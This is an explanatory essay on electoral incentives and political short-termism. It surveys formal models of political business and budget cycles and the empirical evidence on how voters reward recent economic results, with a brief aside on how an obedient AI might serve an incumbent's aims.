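# Elections, political business cycles and the reward for visible short-term results

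## What elections are said to reward

Political short-termism is a government's preference for policies that bring benefits soon over policies that would bring larger benefits later. Economists and political scientists have long suspected that elections encourage it. The incumbent, the person or party in office at the time of an election, has good reason to produce results that voters can see before polling day, such as growth, jobs or a new road, and less reason to spend money and goodwill on something whose benefits will arrive under a successor. Bonfiglioli and Gancia's *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia* (2013) quotes Jean-Claude Juncker, for many years prime minister of Luxembourg, complaining that leaders know what needs doing, but not how to win the next election once they have done it.

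The phrase "political business cycle" goes back to the Polish economist Michał Kalecki, in *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943). Kalecki's cycle came out of class struggle, and elections had no particular part in it. Economists now use the phrase for William Nordhaus's version, from 1975. Until then, most economists had modelled the government as a benevolent planner, according to *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus* (Dubois, 2016). Nordhaus replaced the planner with an incumbent who cares only about re-election, and showed that such an incumbent would push unemployment down before a vote and let it rise afterwards. The political scientist Edward Tufte followed with *Political Control of the Economy* (1978), which set out evidence, mostly American and post-war, that the economy decides elections and that some presidents had deliberately stimulated it. Tufte later gave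 part of the credit to Richard Nixon, whose conduct in 1972 came out in the Watergate hearings. The suspicion is much older. *The Political Business Cycle After 25 Years* (Drazen, 2001) notes that Tufte's book opens with a complaint from 1814 that quiet prosperity does far less for a government than "those damned spurts which Pitt used to have just in the nick of time".

### Three links

The claim is that voters reward incumbents for recent and visible results, that governments respond by timing and choosing their policies with the next vote in mind, and that long-term policy investment suffers as a result. Each of these steps can hold while the next one fails, so evidence about what voters do is not enough to show what happens to pensions or the climate, even if the whole account sounds plausible.

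The link about voters rests on retrospective voting, which means voting for or against an incumbent on the basis of past results. (*Quality Control*, a book about experiments on the subject, also calls it "performance voting"; "economic voting" is retrospective voting based on the economy.) Retrospective voting favours the short term when voters give the last months of a term more weight than earlier ones, a habit called recency weighting. If they weighed all four years equally, a government would have no reason to save its good news for the end. Lenz (2014), in *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*, writes that voters in American presidential elections usually keep the president's party if the economy is improving before the vote and usually turn to the challenger if it isn't, which Lenz considers close to choosing a president by tossing a coin. Most researchers regard the habit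 as irrational, or at best as a crude shortcut. Achen (2012), in *When Is Myopic Retrospection Rational?*, asks whether it might sometimes be sensible. Voters do have some grounds for discounting the first year of a term, because it still carries the effects of the previous government's decisions.

Even if voters do behave this way, the government may be unable to take advantage. Drazen reviewed a quarter of a century of research and found wide agreement that the economy sways American elections, with similar results elsewhere. But there was much less hard evidence than the conventional wisdom would suggest that governments in developed countries engineer booms before elections. One possible reason is that the Federal Reserve, rather than the president, sets American interest rates. Another is that voters who have lived through one boom and the slump after it ought to punish the next attempt.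 A third is that timing a boom to an election is difficult. In a 1971 speech that Dubois quotes, Milton Friedman said he would confidently predict a four-year cycle, with unemployment at its lowest in presidential election years, if the authorities had highly precise knowledge of the short-term effects of their policies and no firm rule to bind them. They had no such knowledge. In 1980 the American economy was dismal, as Tufte acknowledged, and Jimmy Carter lost. Retrospective voting predicts that defeat, but a president who controlled the economy would probably have avoided a weak economy in an election year.

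Governments may also be wrong to expect loose budgets to win votes. Bonfiglioli and Gancia cite several studies in which loose budgets either did not help an incumbent's chances or hurt them, including one by Adi Brender and Allan Drazen that covers 74 countries from 1960 to 2003. In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's own model, politicians might still have a reason to neglect the future. Voters want to keep able politicians, but they see only current performance and cannot tell how much of it comes from ability and how much from skimping on investment. They expect every incumbent to skimp and discount performance accordingly, so skimping gains the incumbent nothing. But an incumbent who invested properly would produce weaker current results and be more likely to lose, because voters would blame a lack of ability.

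A long-term policy investment is a policy that imposes costs now for larger benefits after the next election. There is less evidence that elections discourage such policies than the frequency of the claim suggests. In *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism*, a review of 57 empirical and experimental studies, Ogami (2024) observes that several writers on short-termism trace their argument to Nordhaus. But Nordhaus was writing about stimulus before elections and austerity after them. A government could bring its roadworks forward by six months in every election year and still build as many roads over a decade. Researchers who have studied investment directly have reached mixed findings. Across 125 countries, ruling parties produced fewer new environmental laws and regulations in the year before a legislative election. Members of the US House of Representatives, from both parties, were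 more likely to vote for environmental measures as an election approached. In Canada, researchers found no sign that a nearby election made local politicians less willing to invest in infrastructure.

Even where a government plainly neglects the future, elections may not be the cause. Ogami discusses other possible causes: lobbying by industries that would bear the cost, doubts about whether the next government will continue the policy, and the fact that people not yet born have no vote. Voters who reject a carbon tax may also be willing to wait for its benefits but think someone else should pay. Short-term thinking is not always harmful, and CUSP's *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, an essay from a British research centre, specifically targets "harmful short-termism". A government is right to think short-term when it postpones a new harbour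 so that it can feed people after a flood.

### Cycles, motives and effects

A political business cycle is a rise in growth or a fall in unemployment that policy produces before an election and that reverses afterwards. A political budget cycle is a change in spending, taxes or deficits that follows the election calendar, whether or not the economy responds. A finance minister can raise pensions in the spring before a vote, but getting unemployment down by the autumn is harder, so it would not be surprising to find budget cycles in places that have no political business cycles. Drazen concluded that explanations of electoral cycles based on monetary policy were unconvincing in theory and in the data, and that explanations based on the budget did much better.

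Politicians' motives differ too. An opportunistic government wants to stay in office and treats policy as a means to that end. Nordhaus (1989) wrote that "voters care about the economy while politicians care about power". A partisan government wants particular outcomes. In the theory that Douglas Hibbs developed in 1977, left-wing parties accept more inflation to get lower unemployment, and conservative parties make the opposite choice. Either motive will make the economy move with elections, but opportunism should affect it before the vote and partisanship afterwards, once the winners start making policy. According to Drazen, the United States has a clear partisan pattern, with weaker economic activity early in Republican administrations than early in Democratic ones. This is good evidence that the parties want different things, but not that either of them panders to voters with short memories.

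Elections can change policy through an incentive effect, in which officials act differently because they want to be re-elected, or through a selection effect, in which voters change which kinds of officials hold office by keeping some and removing others. A mayor might repave the high street and leave the water mains unrepaired. This is an incentive effect if the mayor would have fixed the mains had there been no coming vote. It is a selection effect if the mayor never cared about the mains and has the job because voters removed a predecessor who did.

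The difference matters in practice because a rule against standing for a second term removes the mayor's incentive but does nothing to improve the sort of person who wins office. It may even make selection worse. In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, a one-term limit raises investment, but politicians put in less effort and voters can no longer remove incompetent ones. The limit can leave society better off only when the private rewards of office are high and long-term policies matter a good deal relative to effort and selection.

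### Horizon, visibility and measurability

Discussions of "short-term results" tend to conflate three properties that can vary independently. Horizon is how long a result takes to arrive, and here it is short if the result arrives before the next vote. Visibility is how easily voters can observe a result and trace it to the incumbent before they vote. Measurability is whether anyone, such as a national statistics office, can measure the result reliably.

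Paying down public debt takes years of higher taxes or lower spending, but anyone can look up the figure at any point. With a government loan guarantee, taxpayers take on the risk the day the minister signs, and most of them never hear about it. Bonfiglioli and Gancia mention guarantees and off-budget spending as policies that voters have trouble observing. Statisticians measure economic growth over a whole presidential term, but voters barely see it. Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, found in a series of surveys and experiments that American voters intend to judge presidents on cumulative growth but, without that figure readily to hand, end up judging by the election-year economy.

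Slow policies can also have an early, visible part. A government can hold a ground-breaking ceremony this summer for a railway that will carry no passengers for ten years. Something similar may explain the pre-election votes in the House of Representatives, since an environmental law might take decades to produce results but the vote for it is public immediately.

The remedy depends on whether the problem is that results come too late or that voters cannot see them. Longer terms of office would help with delay but would do little to make results visible. Better statistics would also do little if voters never looked at them. In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, politicians neglect the future only when benefits are delayed and government actions are hidden from voters. When a policy's costs and benefits fall in the same period, electoral incentives can lead politicians to the choice that is best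 for society. When the benefits come later, giving voters a partial view of what the government is doing reduces the neglect under some conditions and makes no difference under others.

### The question about AI, and the evidence

One aim of AI safety research is what might be called obedient AI, which reliably does what its principal (the person or body it acts for) asks and has no aims that conflict with the principal's. Giving such a system to a government would increase what the government can do without changing what it wants, which depends partly on what keeps it in office. An incumbent could use the system to find the spending that would win the most votes by November, or to plan flood defences for 2060. The system would serve either purpose equally well, so its use would depend on the pressures on the incumbent. Friedman also made his four-year cycle conditional on precise knowledge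 of what policy does in the short run, and capable AI could conceivably supply some of that knowledge.

Researchers have tested the three links in different ways. A formal model can show that a pre-election boom, or neglect of the future, follows from certain assumptions about voters and politicians, though the assumptions may be false. Election results show which past conditions go together with votes for the incumbent. These results test only the link about voters, and they are hard to interpret. *Quality Control* argues for experiments because governments don't get good or bad economies at random, and because it is hard to separate an incumbent's contribution from the effects of events elsewhere. In an experiment, researchers can assign the track records that voters judge, but the setting is artificial. Researchers can also survey politicians as well as voters, and can ask politicians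 what they think voters reward.

Researchers test whether governments respond by examining budget and growth figures around election dates. The many studies of this kind disagree, so meta-analysis is useful. It summarizes their results statistically and often tests whether journals have published the striking results and left out the dull ones. The most direct way to study the incentive effect is to compare officials who can stand again with those who cannot, although officials in their last term also have more experience and have already survived a round of selection. Studying rules that take decisions away from incumbents, such as those that make a central bank independent, gives some idea of whether the pressure can be weakened. Case histories of governments that did invest for the long term bear on the last link. A single good case proves that an elected government can pay now for a benefit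 decades away, but case histories don't show how often governments pass up the chance.

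## Formal models of election-year policy

To build a formal model of elections, an economist specifies what voters want, what they can observe and what the incumbent controls, then works out which policy would win the incumbent the most votes. In Nordhaus's 1975 model, voters have short memories and the incumbent exploits this. Most later theorists kept the ambitious incumbent but changed the voters, to find out whether the strategy would still work if voters understood it.

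### Nordhaus's cycle

The economy in the model follows a Phillips curve, which means that a government can buy extra output and jobs with inflation, though only with inflation that people did not expect. Suppose workers settle their wages for the year on the assumption that prices will rise by 3%. If prices rise by 5% instead, labour turns out cheaper than anyone planned, and firms hire. In the notation of Drazen,

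x = π − πᵉ

where x is output relative to its sustainable level, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected. Nordhaus lets the incumbent choose π.

Voters dislike both inflation and a weak economy. Their dissatisfaction in any one year is a "loss":

L = (π − π₀)² + a(x − x₀)²

Here π₀ and x₀ are the inflation and output voters want, and a is the weight they put on output relative to inflation. Because the gaps are squared, one very bad year does more damage than two mediocre ones.

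At the election, voters add up the losses of the whole term, but they shrink the older ones by a forgetting factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. For a four-year term that gives

Votes = N(L₄ + δL₃ + δ²L₂ + δ³L₁) + luck

where L₄ is the loss in the election year and N falls as the total in the brackets rises. The luck term means that an incumbent can do everything right and still lose.

The last part of the model concerns expectations, which are adaptive. Each year people look at how far their last forecast of inflation was out and correct it by some fraction θ of the error:

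new πᵉ = old πᵉ + θ(π − old πᵉ)

This formula includes neither the election calendar nor what the government is likely to do next. Drazen points out that these voters look backwards both when they forecast prices and when they vote.

The incumbent's best plan relies on the delay in expectations. Shortly before the vote, the government lets inflation exceed what people expect, which raises output at once. Expectations catch up only after the vote, so the new term opens with high expected inflation, and another boom would require even higher inflation. The government therefore engineers a recession to bring expectations down, keeps the economy slack for most of the term, and repeats the cycle before the next election.

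Dubois gives a simpler version in which a term has two halves and people expect inflation in each half to match the previous half's. In an invented example, voters want output two points above the sustainable level, and their loss in each half is the square of output's shortfall from that target, plus twice the inflation rate. Inflation starts at 4%, and each point of unexpected inflation raises output by one point.

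| Policy | Inflation in the two halves | Loss, first half | Loss, second half | Total if the first half counts for half | Total if both halves count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold steady | 4%, 4% | 12 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Slump, then boom | 3%, 4% | 15 | 9 | 16.5 | 24 |
| Steady, then boom | 4%, 5% | 12 | 11 | 17 | 23 |

If voters are forgetful, no policy serves the government better than the slump followed by a boom. This policy also returns inflation to 4%, so the government can repeat it every term. If voters remembered both halves of the term equally well, the government would drop the slump but still create a boom at the end, because the resulting rise in inflation would come in the next term. Even when voters remember well, an incumbent gains by delaying the harm from its policies until after the election, as long as voters judge only the past.

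This is also why average inflation ends up too high in the model. Nordhaus (1989), in *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle*, simulated economies that began with inflation of 0 or 16%. In both cases, inflation moved towards a long-run average that depended on how much voters minded it. Unemployment was high in the first half of each term and low in the second.

The size of the cycle depends heavily on how fast voters forget. Findley (2015), in *Hyperbolic Memory Discounting and the Political Business Cycle*, notes that Nordhaus originally assumed memories fade at 3% a year, whereas some later estimates range from 50% to 144%. At the highest rate Findley tried, the model implausibly has unemployment swinging between 4% and 95% every four years. Findley then replaced the constant rate of forgetting with a pattern that psychologists have documented since the 1890s, in which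 recent memories fade quickly and old ones slowly. These voters still remember something of an early slump, so the government avoids a deep one, and the swing in unemployment shrinks to less than three percentage points. The average for American recessions since 1948 is 3.4 points. The similarity makes the model more plausible but is little evidence that elections caused those recessions. Findley also suggests that cycles this small might explain why researchers have had mixed success in finding them.

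### What forgetting does to a long-term project

Nordhaus worked mostly with inflation and unemployment, but wrote in 1989 that the analysis applies to any decision that trades the present against the future. Wherever voters only partly understand such a trade-off, parties will be tempted to shift consumption from the future to the present. His examples included delays in treating toxic and nuclear waste, the cover-up of losses at American savings-and-loan banks, and foreign borrowing by Latin American governments in the 1970s, which raised wages at the time at the expense of later wages.

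A small calculation shows how strong the temptation is. If voters halve the weight of a year with each year that passes, δ is 0.5. This is a continuous rate of about 69% a year, well within the range of estimates that Findley cites. The four years of a term then have weights of ⅛, ¼, ½ and 1, or about 7, 13, 27 and 53% of the verdict.

Suppose a flood barrier costs 1 in year 3 and returns 3 in year 6. At the election at the end of year 4, the cost counts for 27% of its real size and the benefit does not count at all. The barrier therefore scores about −0.27 and slightly hurts the mayor, even though it returns three times its cost to the town.

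The barrier loses votes at that first election mainly because its benefit comes in year 6, after the vote. Voters who weighed all four years equally would still give it −0.25, which is hardly better than the score from forgetful voters. Forgetting even helps a government that spends early, since a barrier paid for in year 1 would score only −0.07. Forgetting does more harm at the following election, at the end of year 8, when the benefit is two years old. Voters with δ at 0.5 then give 0.40 of credit for it, whereas voters who weighed the years equally would give 0.75. Whoever is in office by then gets the credit, so a mayor who cares equally about both results would have to be at least two-thirds sure of surviving the first election before the barrier was worth building. If voters weighed the years equally, a one-third chance would be enough.

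A handout just before the vote has the opposite profile. If it gives voters 1 in year 4 and takes 3 from them in year 5, it adds 0.53 to the mayor's score at the first election and subtracts 0.20 at the second. The town is worse off by 2, but the mayor gains a net 0.33, even though voters hold the mayor responsible for the whole loss.

Nordhaus considered a party that cares only about policy and values every year equally. It would face the same pressure, because if it shifts a little consumption from just after one election to just before the next, it loses almost nothing by its own standards and gains votes it needs to carry out its programme. So a government that cares only about policy may still look opportunistic before an election.

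### Why should voters fall for it?

Dubois notes that Nordhaus's article appeared in April 1975, the same month that Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace published the article that launched the "rational expectations revolution" in economics. People with rational expectations use all the information they have, including their knowledge of what the government wants, and so do not keep making the same mistake. This undermines Nordhaus's model of both workers and voters. Workers who know that an election is coming will build the usual pre-election inflation into their wage demands, so the inflation will create no jobs. Voters will recognise that a slump will follow the boom. In Dubois's two-half version of the model, a government facing people who foresee its policy can do no better than zero inflation throughout.

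Rogoff and Sibert (1988), in *Elections and Macroeconomic Policy Cycles*, took the argument further. A government can cut taxes or raise benefits before an election without relying on a Phillips curve, but it is still unclear why voters would take a badly timed tax cut, which is bad policy, as a sign that the government will do well over the next four years. Nordhaus had conceded in 1975 that the cycle would disappear once voters understood it.

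One reply is that people are not that rational, and Nordhaus defended adaptive expectations on those grounds in 1989. This reply has some merit, and Findley cites much later research that supports it. But a theory that depends on the public never learning is fragile, especially over the dozen or more elections in an adult's lifetime. The more influential reply appeared more than ten years after the criticism. It accepts that voters fully understand the game and assumes only that the government knows something they do not.

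### Cutting taxes to look competent

In Rogoff and Sibert's model, the government knows how competent it is, but voters do not. Every government has to supply the same public services, and a competent one needs less revenue to do so. Competence lasts at least partly into the next term, so voters have reason to look for signs of it. The government sets taxes at the start of an election year, and voters see their tax bills before they vote. They find out only after the election whether the government fell short and had to print money to cover the gap. Printing money acts as a hidden tax through inflation and does more damage than an open tax. Before the vote, a low tax bill could therefore mean either an efficient government or a shortfall to come.

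Suppose an able government can provide public services for 90, while a less able one needs 100. If voters took a tax bill of 90 as proof of ability, the less able government would also charge 90 and print the missing 10. So the able government cuts taxes further, perhaps to 80, and prints 10 to cover the gap. A less able government would have to print 20 to match it, and the damage from printing rises steeply enough to deter it, so it charges 100. Voters who see a bill of 80 correctly conclude that their government is able, but the money it printed causes needless inflation.

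Rogoff and Sibert solve the model for governments across a range of competence levels. The least competent governments do not distort taxes at all, because voters would see through them. Middling governments distort the most. Highly competent ones distort less, since they are already so far ahead that a slightly better reputation would win few extra votes. If an incompetent government becomes more popular for some unrelated reason, it will distort more, because it has more to gain from a small deception. No government distorts taxes in years without an election, because voters will have learned the truth before they next vote.

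The result holds only if the incumbent cares at least a little about the public. A government that cared only about winning would do any amount of damage for the slightest gain in votes, so voters could no longer learn anything from low taxes. The authors stress that the model does not directly explain a cycle in unemployment. They also don't regard the distortion as a case against elections, because elections still give the public a more competent government on average.

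Rogoff (1990), in *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles*, brought this reasoning closer to the complaint about long-term investment by letting the government choose how to divide its spending as well as how much to tax. Voters see taxes and everyday public spending before they vote, but public investment only a period later. An able government can prove its ability by providing more of what voters can see than a less able one could afford to, and it finds the money by cutting investment. Well-informed voters therefore take the cut as a sign of ability.

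Rogoff's model gives no reason to expect governments to neglect investment outside election years, so the harm may be limited to a delay. Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, in which voters cannot tell low investment from high ability, comes closer to explaining chronic neglect. In Rogoff's model, a ban on election-year giveaways would protect investment but remove the evidence voters use to tell good governments from bad, a drawback it would not have in Nordhaus's model.

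### When the government does not know either

These signalling models assume that politicians know how competent they are. Nordhaus observed that politicians are often the last people to discover their own incompetence. Dubois credits Susanne Lohmann with the first model to drop this assumption, in 1998. In this newer type of model, the government knows no more than voters do about its own ability, but it can take steps that voters do not see. Economists call this a moral hazard problem; a plainer name is "hidden effort".

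Shi and Svensson use a model of this type in *Conditional Political Budget Cycles*. A finance minister must set the budget before knowing how well the government will perform. By election day, voters will see the quality of public services, but not all of the borrowing, and they will take good services as a sign of ability. The minister therefore borrows to improve services, as any other minister would, able or not. Voters expect this and discount what they see, as they do with skimped investment in Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, so a minister who refused to borrow would only look less able than the rest.

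Shi and Svensson add the assumption that some voters are better informed than others. Voters who can recognize the extra borrowing give the incumbent no credit for it, so the incumbent gains only among those who can't. The size of the cycle then depends on how many voters are uninformed and on the rents of office, meaning whatever makes power worth keeping, from prestige to bribes. Both vary a great deal between countries, so researchers can test the prediction.

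The two families of model can produce the same election-year deficit but have different policy implications. If the deficit is a signal, voters learn something from it, and a strict budget rule would leave them less able to choose. If every incumbent runs up the same hidden deficit, voters learn nothing from it, so a rule against it would not leave them worse off, provided the minister could not hide borrowing some other way.

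### Famine and malnutrition

Hidden-effort reasoning does not depend on delay. Mani and Mukand (2007), in *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, use a similar model to explain why a government might neglect something valuable even if all the benefits arrive before the vote. Their leading example is India, which has been remarkably successful at preventing famines since independence but has a very poor record on everyday malnutrition. Malnutrition kills more people than famine, but the deaths are scattered across the country and over the years, while a famine kills many people in one place within a few months.

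A public good can have low visibility even when its results are easy to observe. Anyone can look up a literacy rate, but it depends on parents and teachers as well as ministers, so voters cannot be sure whom to credit or blame.

In the model a government provides two goods, A and B. The result for each is the sum of the government's ability, the resources it puts in and some random noise:

result = ability + resources + noise

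The noise is greater for B. Voters see the results but not the resources, and they estimate ability from the results, giving more weight to the more reliable result. The weights are proportional to "precision", which is 1 divided by the variance (a measure of spread). If ability has a variance of 1 among politicians, and the noise has a variance of 1 for famine prevention and 4 for nutrition, the precisions are 1, 1 and 0.25. Voters then put 44% of the weight on what they believed beforehand, 44% on the famine result and 11% on the nutrition result. One more unit of resources improves the government's reputation four times as much if it goes to famine prevention as it would if it went to nutrition.

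So the government spends more on famine prevention. A benevolent planner would divide resources according to how much voters value each good, but in Mani and Mukand's equilibrium only the relative visibility of the two goods matters. Even if voters had no use for the visible good, the government would provide more of it than of the other. This extreme result partly reflects the assumption that the incumbent cares only about keeping office with the least effort. Voters are right to rely on the clearer evidence, but in doing so they give the government a reason to neglect whatever produces unclear evidence.

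Mani and Mukand also ask what happens as a country becomes more democratic, modeling this as a rising probability that the government must face an election. Without any chance of an election, the incumbent makes no effort on either good. As elections become more likely, total effort rises, but under fairly mild conditions the gap between the visible good and the less visible one also widens. The less visible good may still gain in absolute terms. In an extension, the gap widens only up to an intermediate level of democracy and then narrows, which would fit the fact that highly democratic countries do not generally neglect health or schools.

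In the same extension, countries with similar institutions can end up in very different positions. Voters who expect their government to ignore nutrition will not treat the nutrition figures as a test of its ability, so the government has no reason to improve them. If voters expected more, the figures would become informative and the government would have to act. Mani and Mukand suggest that campaigns to raise awareness might move a country from the first situation to the second.

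### Relief and prevention

Mani and Mukand cite cross-country research in which democracies had lower immunisation coverage than autocracies and spent a higher share of their health budgets on treatment, which is arguably more visible than prevention. Visibility is one explanation for such a bias. In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), Sean Gailmard and John Patty offer another, in which voters may see the prevention but doubt the reasons for it. The need for help is obvious after a flood, but a voter who sees the government paying for a levee beforehand cannot easily tell whether the danger is real or the project is a favour to a contractor with ties to the minister.

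Some invented figures show how much damage the doubt can do. Suppose 80% of officials are honest and pay for prevention only when there is a genuine threat, which happens one year in five. The other 20% take a cut from contractors and always find a reason to build. Out of 100 officials, 16 honest ones and all 20 dishonest ones will be building levees in a typical year. A voter who sees a levee going up should lower their estimate of the chance that the official is honest from 80% to 44%. Relief after a flood doesn't lower that estimate, because the need is obvious and either sort of official would provide it.

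An honest official who sees a real threat has to choose between building the levee and keeping a good reputation. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra reported in 2009 that American voters reward spending on disaster relief and distrust spending on prevention. Such voters could therefore be reasoning well with poor information. If so, reminding them that prevention is cheaper would not help much, since they may already believe it. They would need a way to check that the threat was real, such as a flood forecast from an agency they trust.

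### Choosing good officials or punishing bad results

In the signalling model, the hidden-effort model and Mani and Mukand's model, voters use the past to judge who would govern best in future. John Ferejohn's *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (1986) uses an older idea of accountability, in which politicians are all alike and voters control them by threatening to remove any incumbent who fails to meet a certain standard. The incumbent believes the threat because the challenger would be no better or worse, so voters lose nothing by carrying it out.

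James Fearon's *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) showed how easily the threat to vote out poor performers breaks down. Suppose a town has vowed to throw out any mayor who lets the water mains decay, and the mains decay. On polling day, voters can't change the last four years and can only decide who runs the town for the next four. If the mayor still seems slightly more capable than the challenger, voters who care about the future will keep the mayor. A mayor who foresees this need not take the vow seriously. Even small differences between candidates are enough to make voters choose the better candidate instead of punishing the incumbent. Fearon thought that real voters largely see elections this way. Many of them favour term limits, for example, which would be strange if only the fear of losing office kept politicians honest.

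Whether voters are punishing officials or choosing the better candidate affects how much they can do for the long term. If they could commit themselves to a punishment, they could set any standard they could observe, including one for the state of the mains. Voters who are choosing the better candidate respond to whatever tells them most about ability, which may have little to do with what they value. This is why their preferences drop out of Mani and Mukand's model. But choosing well has an advantage over punishment, because an official who cares about the mains will look after them even when nobody is watching and even in a final term.

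### Possible and common

Small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its implications. In most of the models above, an opportunistic government spends more or taxes less before a vote. In *Do expected downturns kill political budget cycles?*, Bohn and Sturm consider a government that expects a downturn, when tax receipts normally fall and the deficit grows without any decision by ministers. If voters expect the government to offset part of that growth, opportunism leads to a smaller deficit. Researchers could therefore attribute either tight or loose pre-election budgets to electoral motives. The theory is testable only if its author states in advance which circumstances should produce which result.

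In 1989 Nordhaus doubted that a clear pattern would emerge across countries, because their institutions, parties and voters differ so much. He expected any regularity to fade as voters learned to spot it. The models show that bad election-year policy can arise without stupid voters or wicked politicians, which was far from obvious in 1975. They cannot establish that it is common, because that depends on how real voters weigh a term in office, how much those voters can see, and what governments believe about them.

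## What election results show voters reward

For more than fifty years, researchers have measured how voters respond to a government's results. They first compared national election results with economic figures, and later compared counties or households that received a benefit with others that did not.

### The economy and the American vote

Kramer's 1971 paper, *Short-Term Fluctuations in U.S. Voting Behavior, 1896–1964*, tested for retrospective voting by comparing votes for the House of Representatives with the state of the economy. According to Drazen's summary, growth in real income per head and inflation, both in the election year, each helped to predict the incumbent party's vote. *Fluctuations in U.S. Voting Behavior*, a later paper on presidential elections, reports that economic fluctuations explained about half the variation in the congressional vote in Kramer's analysis. It also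 quotes Richard Nixon, who blamed his 1960 defeat on a rise of 452,000 in the number of unemployed people that October, which he said all the speeches and precinct work in the world could not counteract.

The economist George Stigler disputed Kramer's result, concluding in 1973 that the economy did not affect congressional elections. Economists have since revised the pre-war statistics a good deal, and Kiewiet and Udell re-estimated Kramer's model with the new figures in *Twenty-five Years after Kramer*. They found that the effect of income growth did not depend much on which income series they used.

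The most influential work is by Ray Fair, an economist at Yale, who published an equation for presidential elections in 1978, based on data from 1916 to 1976. According to Drazen, one extra percentage point of growth in the election year went with about one extra point of the vote for the president's party, and voters seemed to look back no more than a year or two. That effect is large because presidential elections are often close. In six of the seven from 2000 to 2024, the two main candidates finished less than five points apart in the popular vote, so two or three voters in every hundred could have changed who won it by switching sides.

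Fair still updates the equation. In the version that appears in PollyVote's *Fair’s presidential vote equation*, a page on an election-forecasting site, the economic part for a sitting Democratic president is

Democratic share of the two-party vote = … + 0.67G + 0.79Z − 0.72P

G is the annual growth rate of output per head over the first three quarters of the election year. Z is the number of quarters, out of the 15 before the election, in which growth exceeded 3.2% a year, and P is the inflation rate over the same 15 quarters. The other terms include how long the party has held the White House.

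In Fair's equation, the best known in the field, a percentage point of election-year growth (G) adds about two-thirds of a point to the incumbent party's vote share, somewhat less than Fair first estimated. But the equation also counts quarters of strong growth (Z) and measures inflation (P) over nearly the whole term. A strong quarter in a president's first spring adds 0.79 points through Z, as much as one in the last summer, although the later quarter also raises G. Inflation in the first year lowers the vote share as much as inflation in the fourth. The equation therefore describes voters who give the election year extra weight but still remember earlier years.

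It is hard to establish how far back voters look, partly because researchers have rarely studied the question. Larry Bartels points out that nearly all analyses of economic voting have covered only the election year or part of it. Christopher Achen and Bartels called their 2004 paper on the subject *Musical Chairs* because they argue that an incumbent's survival depends heavily on how the economy happens to be doing at election time.

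The data are also limited. The United States has held only 28 presidential elections since 1916, and Fair uses them to estimate eight coefficients. His equation's typical error is about three percentage points, so a forecast of 50% is compatible with anything from a clear defeat to a comfortable win. With so few elections, it is hard to tell whether voters remember six months or two years, because an economy that is growing well in the summer was usually growing well the previous winter too. Drazen reports that the second and third quarters of the election year may matter most, but that Fair did not have enough data to be sure. A researcher can also try many definitions of a good economy until one fits. But the form of Fair's equation has not changed since shortly before the 1992 election, so the forecasts since then have been proper tests.

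The 2024 election was one of these tests, and it came after a term of fairly good growth but high inflation. Two years ahead, Fair predicted that the Democrats would get 48.2% of the two-party vote. The final forecast, a few days before the election, was 49.5%, and they got 49.3%. With the coefficients above, inflation one point lower over the term would have raised that final forecast to about 50.2%. Jacobson (2025) attributes Donald Trump's victory partly to swing voters who were unhappy enough with the economy and illegal immigration to overlook his character.

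This does not fit the simplest version of recency weighting. American inflation peaked in mid-2022 and was below 3% by the 2024 election, so voters who considered only that year's inflation rate had little to complain about. Many voters either remembered the inflation of 2022 or were judging the level of prices, which had not fallen.

Incumbents also did badly in much of the rest of the world in 2024. The British Conservatives lost office in a landslide, India's BJP lost its outright majority, and Japan's governing coalition lost its majority. But Mexico's ruling party, Morena, won the presidency by about thirty points, even though inflation there had passed 8% two years earlier. High inflation hurts incumbents, but it doesn't decide an election by itself.

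### Growth and deficits in other countries

Brender and Drazen (2006), in *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?*, studied 347 election campaigns in 74 democracies between 1960 and 2003, looking for a connection between leaders' re-election and growth, inflation and the budget. Their results on growth differ from the American ones. Growth helped leaders only in less developed countries and new democracies, where voters responded to growth over the whole term rather than in the election year. Low inflation helped only in developed countries.

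The paper offers some possible reasons. Voters in a small, open economy may realise that their government has limited influence over growth, whereas the United States is large and relatively closed. A sudden spurt of growth just before an election may also look suspicious. In international surveys, people in new democracies were more likely than people in old ones to name growth or a stable economy as their country's most important goal.

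This finding is in some tension with Drazen's earlier review, which listed Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain among the countries where the economy influences the vote much as it does in America. But the studies in that review mostly tracked changes in votes or popularity, whereas Brender and Drazen looked at whether leaders stayed in office. A good economy might add two points to a government's vote in every country without changing who governs in most of them.

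Brender and Drazen found that larger deficits did not improve a leader's chances of reelection in any group of countries they examined, whether rich or poor, old democracies or new. In developed countries, and especially in old democracies, deficits reduced those chances, whether they came in the election year or earlier in the term. Studies of state and local elections in the United States, Israel and Colombia had already found that voters punished loose budgets.

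Perhaps many voters are fiscal conservatives, or at least recognise a pre-election giveaway and resent it. But it is uncertain whether borrowing causes governments to lose. A government that expects to lose may borrow heavily to try to save itself and then lose anyway, which would make borrowing look more damaging than it was.

Klomp and de Haan (2013), in *Political budget cycles and election outcomes*, reached a different conclusion with data from 65 democracies between 1975 and 2005. They first estimated how elections affected the budget in each country and found little effect in most. The budget balance worsened significantly around elections in 23 countries, by between 0.13% (Italy) and 2.56% (Turkey), and spending rose significantly in 24. They then examined whether such election-year departures from normal policy helped governing parties.

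Larger deficits and higher spending in election years helped governing parties slightly. A one-point rise in the deficit, beyond what a country's circumstances would predict, went with an extra 0.4 points of the vote for a governing party, and a similar rise in spending went with about 0.6. The extra growth that this spending produced added only another 0.03 points. Even in the five countries with the strongest deficit cycles, deficits added only about three-quarters of a point on average. In the five countries where spending rose most before elections, it added about five points, which is enough to decide many elections. The evidence for deficits was weaker than the evidence for spending and just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

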